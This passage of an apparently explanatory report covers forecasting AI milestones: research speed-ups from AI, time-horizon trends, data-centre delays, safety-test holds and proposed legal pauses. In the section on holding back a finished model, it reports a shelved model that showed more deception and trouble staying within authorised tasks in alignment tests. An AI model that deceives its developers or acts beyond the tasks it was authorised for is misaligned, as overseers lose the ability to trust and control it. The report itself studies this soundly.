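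2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally, and computing power is unchanged, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing. She puts the figure needed by now at perhaps 10.

Cotra notes that this roughly matches the October staff polls. The match is weak support, because METR gave those polls little weight and her result depends heavily on the second step. In Tadepalli's version, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Tripling progress takes 7.4 times the labour if research compute stays the same, but three times the labour if research compute also triples.

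### What the AI Futures Project inferred

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate from METR's figures that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 = 1.74). In August, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

They responded by moving their date for a *superhuman AI researcher* earlier, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. They all now expect it in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

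| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending speed-ups reported by staff | mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up gained per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7 speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

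The dates agree fairly well, but most of the methods depend on data from Anthropic, so an error there would affect several rows at once. The date in the last row is the most fragile. The researchers ran their model many times with different assumptions and kept the runs that matched the new estimate. The model had given such a speed-up a very low probability, so the date comes from its extreme cases. The date moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. The researchers could not firmly establish why their model had been wrong.

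A simpler calculation from the group's August update shows how much depends on today's speed-up. It predicts when AI will automate coding, by assuming that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((final speed-up − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, a final speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of five months, which gives a wait of 21 months, until May 2028. The wait would be 13 months if the current speed-up were 4, and five months if it were 10. Estimates of how much AI speeds up individual workers run from 1.04 to 12, so the date depends on a number nobody has measured well.

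### Google's and OpenAI's figures

In October, by contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google's capability index had risen steadily and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

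A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The two accounts can both be true if AI does more of the work while each gain takes more work to find. Incentives may also matter, because an interview promotes a company, while finding a large speed-up in a safety report could oblige it to add safeguards. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers Anthropic's August report, found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Companies' reports can therefore lag behind events, but this does not show that Google's did.

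OpenAI has published the most detail about how its researchers use AI. In its November figures, according to Udinmwen, AI agents working without human help succeeded at 46% of research tasks of two to four hours and 79% of checks of training runs. The agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in *inference*, the work of running a finished model. OpenAI still describes people as central to the research.

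By a rough calculation, if agents instantly finished 46% of a researcher's work and didn't help with the rest, the researcher would need 54% of the original time and so work 1.85 times as fast. Under Cotra's assumptions, this would make software progress 1.36 times as fast (the square root of 1.85) and overall progress about 1.18 times as fast.

The estimate of 1.18 is close to what Greenblatt expected and well below the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues infer for Anthropic. It may be too low, because failed attempts can still save time and agents can run experiments that people would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic may also be ahead of OpenAI in using its own models. But the gap is a reason not to assume that every company is moving as fast as Anthropic.

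### Naam's critique of time horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do at work. He compared benchmark estimates of time horizons at 80% success with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The ratios rose to 133 and 177 when he used an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best AI available on 1 September, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend or the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

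Critics have objected that the index behind his benchmark estimates may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some real tasks are impossible. The first objection weakens his largest ratios, because the 26.7 hours was converted from an index score rather than measured directly. In May METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. A lead by Anthropic can't explain the ratio of 33, because that ratio compares benchmark and internal figures for the same models.

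Impossible tasks could explain much more. Researchers sometimes ask for things no one could deliver, perhaps because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. The next table assumes that an AI's 50% horizon on possible tasks is five times its 80% horizon, and that success falls smoothly as tasks get longer (a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length).

| Share of tasks that are impossible | The 80% horizon shrinks by a factor of | The 50% horizon shrinks by a factor of |
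|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| 19% | 32 | 1.7 |
| 20% | no horizon at all | 1.8 |

If 19% of the tasks were impossible, that alone would produce almost all of the 33-fold gap but reduce the 50% horizon by less than half. OpenAI's figures fit this pattern to some extent, since its agents finish nearly half of tasks that take two to four hours even though their 80% horizon is about 12 minutes. Someone with the full data could test this explanation by checking whether agents still fail almost a fifth of tasks that take only a minute or two. If they do, length is not the main problem.

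Naam's data still matter for milestones about whole jobs, because real jobs include badly specified tasks. A fair comparison would also need the success rate of skilled people on the same tasks. The evidence on growth so far covers only OpenAI from June to October, too short a period to extrapolate from, but it is a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of real task that an AI can handle.

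### Research that is hard to judge, and goals without a finish line

Much of AI research has no clear measure of progress, whereas highway crews know when a road is finished and genome laboratories could count the DNA letters they had sequenced. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI could judge research by asking models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. In Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

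With 92 pairs, guessing has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. The human figure shows that even experts often disagree. The test covers safety proposals, which are probably harder to judge than a change that raises a benchmark score. AI did much better when researchers could measure the goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han et al., August 2026), AI agents reduced ten measurable faults in small models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. A forecaster should therefore expect a smaller speed-up for milestones that depend on choosing good research questions.

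Goals for automating AI research are also poorly defined. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that September it declared the goal met. By that account, OpenAI met its schedule to the month, an overrun of about 1.0. But OpenAI chose the definition, took the measurements and announced the result. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition and still fail most of those tasks. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and anyone forecasting that date needs to know what success rate the goal requires and how much supervision it allows.

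Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" is numerical but still open to dispute. According to Cotra, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the speed-up must be plausibly linked to automation. She read METR's report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its amended S-1 securities filing (November 2026) that it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. Both accounts can fit the definition, so forecasters should use a version that requires an observed speed-up over stated dates.

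### Why the rate of progress could itself rise

The random-walk method assumes a fixed average rate of improvement. If AI speeds up AI research, the rate instead depends on how good AI already is.

Davidson divides this feedback into stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In simplified form,

rate of progress ∝ (capability)^(a × b − d)

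Here *a* is the percentage increase in research labour from 1% more capability, and *b* is the percentage increase in the rate of progress from 1% more labour. *d* measures how much harder further gains become as capability rises. The formula holds computing power fixed.

If a × b equals d, progress stays exponential and the usual trend forecast works. If a × b is greater than d, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before. The next table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

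| a × b − d | Time for each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1.23 times as long | 7.9 years |
| 0 | the same | 5 years |
| 0.3 | 0.81 times as long | 3.4 years |

Benchmark data would take a while to distinguish the cases, because the difference is small at first. After one doubling, the trend forecast for the second is wrong by only about two months in the bottom row. Even a rate that has risen for a year would not show which case holds, because *a* could have been large that year and become smaller later.

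Davidson thinks METR's findings show that *a* is much larger than he had believed. They also count against the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would cancel any gain from extra labour, because Anthropic's pace has already doubled. But he thinks such a shortage could still slow progress later by making *b* smaller. He considers self-sustaining acceleration more likely than before but far from certain. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused the recent speed-up should conclude instead that progress has become easier, which would make *d* smaller.

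Other delays do not shrink when researchers work faster. A company has to train a new model before it benefits from better software, and Lifland and colleagues lowered their probability of a very fast acceleration when they added this step to their August forecasting model. If people still have to do a tenth of the work, research labour can speed up at most tenfold, even if AI does the rest instantly. METR foresaw no obvious bottleneck over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. IFP, a US think tank, found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but considered the effect of this automation on the pace of capabilities progress less well understood.

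AI progress could speed up even if the feedback is not strong enough to sustain itself. Davidson expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even then. Forecasts that extend the current trend past full automation would therefore give dates that are too late, unless something outside the research slowed progress.

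## Estimating delays from data centres, power, safety tests and law

Even if research speeds up, other delays can hold up the use of a new AI system. Companies train and run their models in data centres, which take years to build, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. A company may also hold back a model that fails its safety tests, and a government could forbid the work. A forecaster should estimate these delays separately.

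### Which parts of a data centre repeat

Data centres are the part of AI development most like the projects in the overrun tables, but much of the work is repetitive. Identical racks of chips fill a hall, and a large site has many similar halls. Stargate, a $500 billion programme by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, has its most advanced site in Abilene, Texas. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, each of the site's eight buildings supplies about 103 megawatts (MW) to its chips. OpenAI could use the first building while crews were still working on the others.

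Repetition seems to have made construction faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 US projects due in 2025, which the company tracked by satellite. The median build took five months less than in older planning figures, and very large sites were built about as quickly as smaller ones. SynMax sells this data. Its median also leaves out the most extreme delays, so it describes projects that went reasonably well.

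Getting electricity involves more outside parties. A builder can either wait for a grid connection or build a power station. In Northern Virginia, a connection used to take two years and now takes up to seven, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. A power station needs turbines, fuel and a pollution permit. Crusoe, the company that built Abilene, bought turbines derived from jet engines because the wait for the standard kind had reached seven years. Transformers take two to three years to arrive, while a data centre can be built in 18 to 24 months, according to *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026).

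### The slowest part sets the date

A data centre cannot run until everything it needs is in place:

opening date = latest of (buildings, power, chips, permits)

At its Prometheus site in Ohio, for example, Meta put many of the chips in weatherproof tents to save time. By the end of August 2026, 12 tents in the northern part of the site looked finished but had no power, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Epoch AI expected six of them to start in November, when a gas plant was due to open, and the other six in about July 2028, when another plant should be ready. Putting up the second six faster would not have let them start any sooner.

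The rule also makes the whole site later than its typical part. Suppose the buildings, power and chips each have an even chance of being ready by January 2028, and their delays are independent. The chance that all three are ready by then is one in eight. For the site to have an even chance of being ready by a given date, each part needs a 79% chance, so the site's even-chance date is roughly the date by which each part has an 80% chance of being ready. In the UK government's schedule data, the 80% point for road, rail and IT projects was about 1.6 times the planned duration. Three such parts, each planned for 24 months, would have an even chance of all being ready after about 38 months. In practice, a shortage of electricians or a hostile local council may delay several parts together, which makes the even-chance date somewhat earlier.

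### Forecast and actual dates at large sites

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) used satellite images, permits and company statements to forecast when five US sites would each reach one gigawatt (1,000 MW) of total power. The next table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates for each site. The later estimates give the power available to the chips, so I convert them to total power by multiplying by 1.3, the typical ratio according to Epoch AI.

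| Site and main user | Forecast for 1 GW | Reached, or now expected | Slip in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | not by late November 2026 | at least 8 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | about April 2027 | 11 |
| Abilene, Texas (OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 |

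All five sites slipped, by a median of four months. The two longest slips are the least certain. Epoch AI had called Fayetteville borderline from the start, and its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* estimated the site's chip power at 636 MW in July, or about 830 MW in total. At Prometheus, Epoch AI later stopped counting some buildings that were not for AI, according to its *Changelog*, so part of the slip is a correction to the forecast.

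For the three sites that have reached a gigawatt, the overrun is 1.1 to 1.3 counted from the start of construction and 1.4 to 2.1 counted from November 2025. An outsider made these forecasts when construction was well under way, and the dates they gave were still too early.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, also set its own target of a gigawatt in 12 months for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the start of land clearing to February 2025 and estimates that the chips had 946 MW by mid-June 2026, so the site took about 15 months to get close to a gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported satellite images suggesting that the site had only 350 MW of cooling in January 2026, when xAI was already claiming a gigawatt. A company's announcement that a site is finished may therefore need checking as much as its forecast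 does.

Its predecessor was much faster. xAI began work in April 2024 and had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running 131 days later, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. xAI saved time by converting an old factory and generating its own electricity. Cleanview counted 35 gas turbines there at the peak, although the site originally had a permit for 15. Few other builders could find a suitable empty factory, and regulators may not tolerate the same use of turbines elsewhere.

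Crusoe put up the first two buildings at Abilene in 12 months, the fastest pace Cleanview had measured, although Epoch AI thinks only one of them was fully running by then. Building permits gave March 2026 as the finishing date for the third and fourth buildings, 12 months after work on them began. Epoch AI estimates that they started running in late May, while Cleanview reported that they were still offline in June. Either way, they took at least 1.2 times as long as planned. Grid-powered New Carlisle reached a gigawatt before Abilene did, so generating power on site does not always get a data centre to that scale sooner.

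Some builders work quickly but still miss their own deadlines, as SpaceX does with its rockets. In March 2025 the developer DataOne promised to finish the first 50 MW of a New Jersey site for the computing company Nebius in four months. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) report in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that it took 10 or 11 months, which they still consider very fast by industry standards.

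Microsoft (2026) announced in June that it had finished its first building in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, ahead of schedule. But Construction Digital's *Microsoft's AI Megasite* had reported that the site would start operating by early 2026, and Microsoft did not start up the equipment until April. So the building was early only if Microsoft was measuring against a later target date.

Permits have caused the most trouble at Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico. The developers planned two gas power plants and requested a limit for each just below the 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year that would trigger a stricter review. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells, which pollute much less but still need a gas pipeline, and the state had already refused to let the pipeline cross its land. In June Oracle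 was still telling investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027, while Knuhtsen and colleagues expected first power in 2029. In September Oracle sent the developer a *force majeure* notice, claiming under the contract that events beyond a party's control were causing delay (Wheatley 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*).

### How often data centres run late

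Industry surveys mostly count late projects without measuring how late they are. According to E&E News' *Data center construction delays grow*, the research firm Sightline Climate found that developers failed to finish 26% of the data centres planned for 2025 and expected 30–50% of those planned for 2026 to slip into 2027 or later. The median project planned for 2025 therefore opened that year. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reported SynMax's estimate that 40% of sites due in 2026 risked slipping by more than three months, though OpenAI and Oracle denied delays at theirs.

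Ansar and colleagues reported a larger gap. They compared expected with delivered capacity in four markets, and found that builders had delivered between 38% and 70%. Some of their comparisons exaggerate the shortfall:

- The North American figure divides the capacity finished in 2024 by all the capacity under construction, much of which was never due that year.
- One of the European figures compares a forecast for the whole of 2024 with deliveries in its first nine months.
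- The Asian figure divides 2024's additions by the yearly average expected up to 2030, although a growing industry should add less than the average in its early years.

Knuhtsen and colleagues, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, dispute the claim that half of the capacity due in 2026 will be late. They argue that Sightline includes speculative announcements by inexperienced developers, which could never have opened in 2026. Over six months, their forecast of capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for rented sites. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, and a forecast that barely changes can still be wrong. But Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) supports part of the argument. In February, up to 11 gigawatts of the capacity due in 2026 showed no signs of construction, and data centres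 typically take 12 to 18 months to build.

Developers said that nearly 600 US data centre projects, totalling more than 30 gigawatts, would open in 2026. By April, SynMax considered only about 200 of them, totalling about 10 gigawatts, likely to do so. A forecast based on company announcements should therefore assume that about a third of the capacity will arrive in the year promised. A forecast based on sites already under construction should assume a delay of only a few months, because most of the unrealistic projects have dropped out by that stage. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project much safer once it has at least two of the following: land, a defined source of power and approved permits.

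Filings for a Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, give an expected completion date for each building, but Epoch AI adds six months for installing and testing equipment before it counts a building as operational.

### Local opposition

On 3 November 2026, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reported that opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

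These votes will probably delay few of the sites due in 2027, because most of those already have land and permits. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that earlier bans had mostly covered places where nobody was building a data centre. Maine, for example, had less than 5 MW planned when its legislature passed a statewide ban, which the governor vetoed. Knuhtsen and colleagues also found that large companies usually move a blocked project elsewhere.

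That argument is weaker if restrictions spread to the main areas where data centres are being built. *Texas politics may delay Chevron data centre decision* (Stan, 2026) reports that a freeze on state permits could push Chevron's decision on a gas-powered data centre for Microsoft into 2027. Texas has 15 of the 99 large AI sites in Epoch AI's database, more than any other state. Local opposition is therefore a better reason to add delay to forecasts for 2028 and later than to earlier ones, because the later forecasts depend on sites that still need approval.

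### When computing capacity is the limit

Total capacity has kept growing despite delays at data centres, but more slowly than before. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Quarterly additions would grow tenfold in about 15 months at the 2023 rate and in about 30 months at the current one. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

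Late construction delays a forecast by a fixed amount, while the delay from slower growth accumulates over time. If every new site opened four months late, a milestone that depended on those sites would also come about four months late. If capacity doubled each year instead of growing 2.5-fold, a tenfold increase would take about ten months longer, and a hundredfold increase about 20 months longer.

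Researchers disagree about how much progress depends on growth in capacity. Those who think capacity determines the pace can point to Tadepalli's analysis of Anthropic and to Google's account of its own gains. Ansar and colleagues expect the shortage to last for years because it is limited by construction speed rather than money.

However, METR found that growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's speed-up. Better algorithms can also partly make up for missing chips. The next table shows how much this could matter if a milestone needs ten times today's effective compute. It assumes that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the same rate as new capacity, and that algorithms normally improve threefold a year, the measured rate cited in the discussion of Bio Anchors.

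| What improves | Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 2.5-fold | 30 months |
| Chips, and algorithms at the measured rate | 7.5-fold | 14 months |
| Chips, and algorithms at twice that rate (on a log scale) | 22.5-fold | 9 months |

In this calculation, faster research helps even though chips are scarce. But if researchers cannot test new algorithms without more chips, the outcome in the last row is not achievable.

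The rule of the slowest part applies strictly when a milestone needs a fixed amount of hardware. Suppose a company needs a new site to train its next model, the site opens in June 2028, and the research will be ready in December 2027. Halving the remaining research time would not produce the model any sooner unless it let the company train on an existing site. Milestones about widespread use also need hardware. For example, doing a tenth of a country's office work would take enough chips to run millions of tasks at once.

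Companies can sometimes offset delays at their own sites by renting chips elsewhere. Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, though both belong to a competitor. Google agreed to rent 110,000 chips at Colossus 2 for about $920 million a month, according to SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026). A delay at one site therefore matters more for a forecast about its owner than for a forecast of the best AI from any company. Renting only reallocates existing chips, so it cannot make up for an industry-wide delay.

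To judge whether capacity is the limit in a particular forecast, a forecaster can ask whether another 100,000 chips would bring the date forward, and whether another 100 good researchers would. If only the chips would help, the forecaster should use construction dates and ignore faster research. If both would help, a model like the one in the table is better, in which chips and researchers can partly replace each other.

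### Holding back a finished model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in *alignment* tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases (*Managing frontier AI risk*, November 2026).

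The decision delayed the release of a model that already existed. A forecast that OpenAI would build such a system by September could therefore be right, even though a forecast that customers could use it by October was wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited about a month longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra. Because the replacement was a different model, that month does not measure how long it takes to fix a model that fails its tests.

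Forecasts of what AI can do should use evidence about unreleased models, while forecasts of its effect on customers should allow time for safety testing. One public case is too few to estimate the usual delay. Standards may also become stricter as models become more capable, which would make future delays longer than past ones.

Holding back a model might slow the next one if the company cannot safely use the model for research, or if the company loses revenue that would have paid for chips. But the company would not need chips to serve the unreleased model to customers, so it could use more of them for experiments.

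### Bans and pauses that are not law

A legal pause could delay development itself, but none of the broad US proposals has passed. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would pause the development of advanced AI and outlaw both AI that greatly exceeds human abilities and systems with certain warning signs, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026). In November Casar said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

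Nonprofits including Public Citizen have also sued five AI companies in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). A court order might arrive sooner than a new law, but at first it would bind the companies named in the suit. Neither a court order nor a US law would bind companies in China, so a forecast of when the first system is built anywhere should move less than a forecast for an American company.

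A fixed delay would be wrong for laws that may never pass, but a forecaster can estimate the chance of a long pause and combine it with a forecast that assumes no pause. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for 2027, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows development. If a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached by a given date without a pause, and there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) of a pause long enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%. A pause that began only after companies had built the system would not change that chance, though it could delay the system's release.

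## Combining the evidence into one forecast

The possible pause changed a forecast by one multiplication, but most AI forecasts need several corrections of different kinds. Making them in a fixed order helps a forecaster avoid leaving one out or making the same one twice:

1. Define the milestone: what event settles it, who decides, and what success rate it requires.
2. Identify the forecast in hand as a builder's schedule, an outsider's forecast or a trend forecast, and find out what its maker has already corrected for.
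3. Choose a starting distribution with a low, a middle and a high value.
4. Adjust for features of the work, such as repetition or improving tools.
5. Add the slowest part, which may be a data centre, a safety test or a law.
6. State the result as a distribution, and write down what evidence would change it.

The kind of forecast determines the starting distribution.

| Forecast in hand | Middle value | Spread |
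|---|---|---|
| Builder's schedule | planned duration × the median overrun of the reference class | the class's 80th percentile |
| Outsider's forecast | a point between the forecast and the measured trend | wider than the outsider's own range |
| Trend forecast | the trend's own value | the error formula, wider still if the trend has just changed |

Kahneman and Tversky's formula can help set the median of an outsider's forecast, with the trend date used in place of the class average. As an invented example, suppose experts expect a milestone in 2040, the trend points to 2030, and such experts' past forecasts had a correlation of 0.3 with what happened. The corrected date is 2030 + 0.3 × 10, or 2033.

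Features of the work can change how much weight to give a faster rate of progress relative to a slower one, but they do not justify shortening the forecast timeline by a fixed percentage.

### How the required success rate moves the date

For milestones that use time horizons, the required success rate can matter more than any later correction. METR (2026) calculates the horizon at a success rate p as

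horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β (beta) describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 40 hours and the 80% horizon is a fifth of that, which makes β about 0.86. The last column below assumes that horizons at every success rate double every four months.

| Required success rate | Longest task today | Wait until 40-hour tasks reach that rate |
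|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | none |
| 80% | 8 hours | 9 months |
| 90% | 3 hours | 15 months |
| 99% | 12 minutes | 31 months |

So two people who agree about the trend can forecast dates two and a half years apart if one of them requires near-perfect reliability. The bottom row is the least certain because it depends on the exact shape of the far end of the curve.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

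On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year, and in March she explained her reasoning in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The best model METR had measured, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra suspected that the pace had picked up, so she set her median higher, at 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th around 40.

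This was a trend forecast, so the planning fallacy gave no reason to lower it. We still had to choose the rate and the spread. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Over one year, five hours grows to 17 hours at the historical rate and to 33 hours at the 2025 rate.

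Farmer and Lafond's error formula can give the forecast's spread if we supply a volatility. Their line relating a technology's rate of improvement to its volatility gives a volatility of 0.93 at the historical rate, although none of their technologies improved that fast. The table treats this volatility as known and counts six yearly changes in the record.

| Forecast made in January 2026 | 20th percentile | Middle | 80th percentile |
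|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 15 hours | 24 hours | 40 hours |
| Historical trend | 7 hours | 17 hours | 39 hours |
| 2025 trend | 14 hours | 33 hours | 76 hours |
| Equal weight on both trends | 10 hours | 23 hours | 57 hours |

Cotra's median almost exactly matches the equal-weight median, so she made the same compromise between an old and a new rate as Todd did. Her range is much narrower, matching a volatility of about 0.44, roughly half the line's. That may be reasonable, because time horizons could well be steadier than the line's volatility implies, but she had only a few years of data to support this.

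*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) contains METR's latest measurements, published in November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is second-hand and round. If a work week is 40 hours, the result falls on Cotra's 80th percentile and at about the 70th percentile of the equal-weight forecast. Both forecast ranges contain it, and one result cannot show which forecast was better. METR had also added longer and more open-ended tasks since January, so the January and November measurements are not fully comparable.

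The old rate, a doubling every six or seven months, gave a worse forecast. The newsletter Understanding AI calculated in 2026 that if time horizons kept doubling at that rate, AI would complete week-long tasks sometime in 2027.

### A surprising measurement

Cotra came to doubt her forecast within weeks, after METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had released that model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If the estimate is taken at face value, horizons had doubled in two months.

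The measurement was too imprecise to support that conclusion by itself. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the 2025 rate, a forecaster would have expected about 7.4 hours for a model released that soon, which is inside the interval. On a log scale, the gap between 7.4 and 12 is 0.48, which is smaller than the measurement error's standard deviation of roughly 0.64.

Cotra also did not take the 12 hours literally and put more weight on which tasks the models could do. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months. She concluded that the year-end horizon, if anyone could measure it, would be over 100 hours.

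The evidence so far suggests she raised her forecast too much. A horizon of 40 hours is 1.7 times her original median and less than half of her revised guess. METR could still report a longer horizon for a model released before the end of the year, but at the reported pace, reaching her revised guess would take more than four months of progress beyond a 40-hour model.

Cotra made the large revision partly because long tasks may be easier to divide. A team can split up a month-long software project but can't usefully share the debugging of one failing test. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them, with some managing the others, might keep making progress on projects of any size. She doubted that this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. If it partly works, the horizon could rise sharply without a matching jump in ability,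 and forecasters would need a different milestone.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in how long each task takes people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that moves the date of a given horizon by about five months. The error partly cancels when the same tasks supply both the starting point and the result, as in Cotra's forecast, but not when someone uses a horizon to judge whether AI can do a real job. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also bias the results.

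Equal multiples of the time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though each is a tenfold rise. A trend that includes the easier range may overstate the pace of progress over the harder one. This is a reason to widen the forecast's range on the low side as well as the high side.

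### When AI could replace the best AI researchers

This question is still unresolved. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

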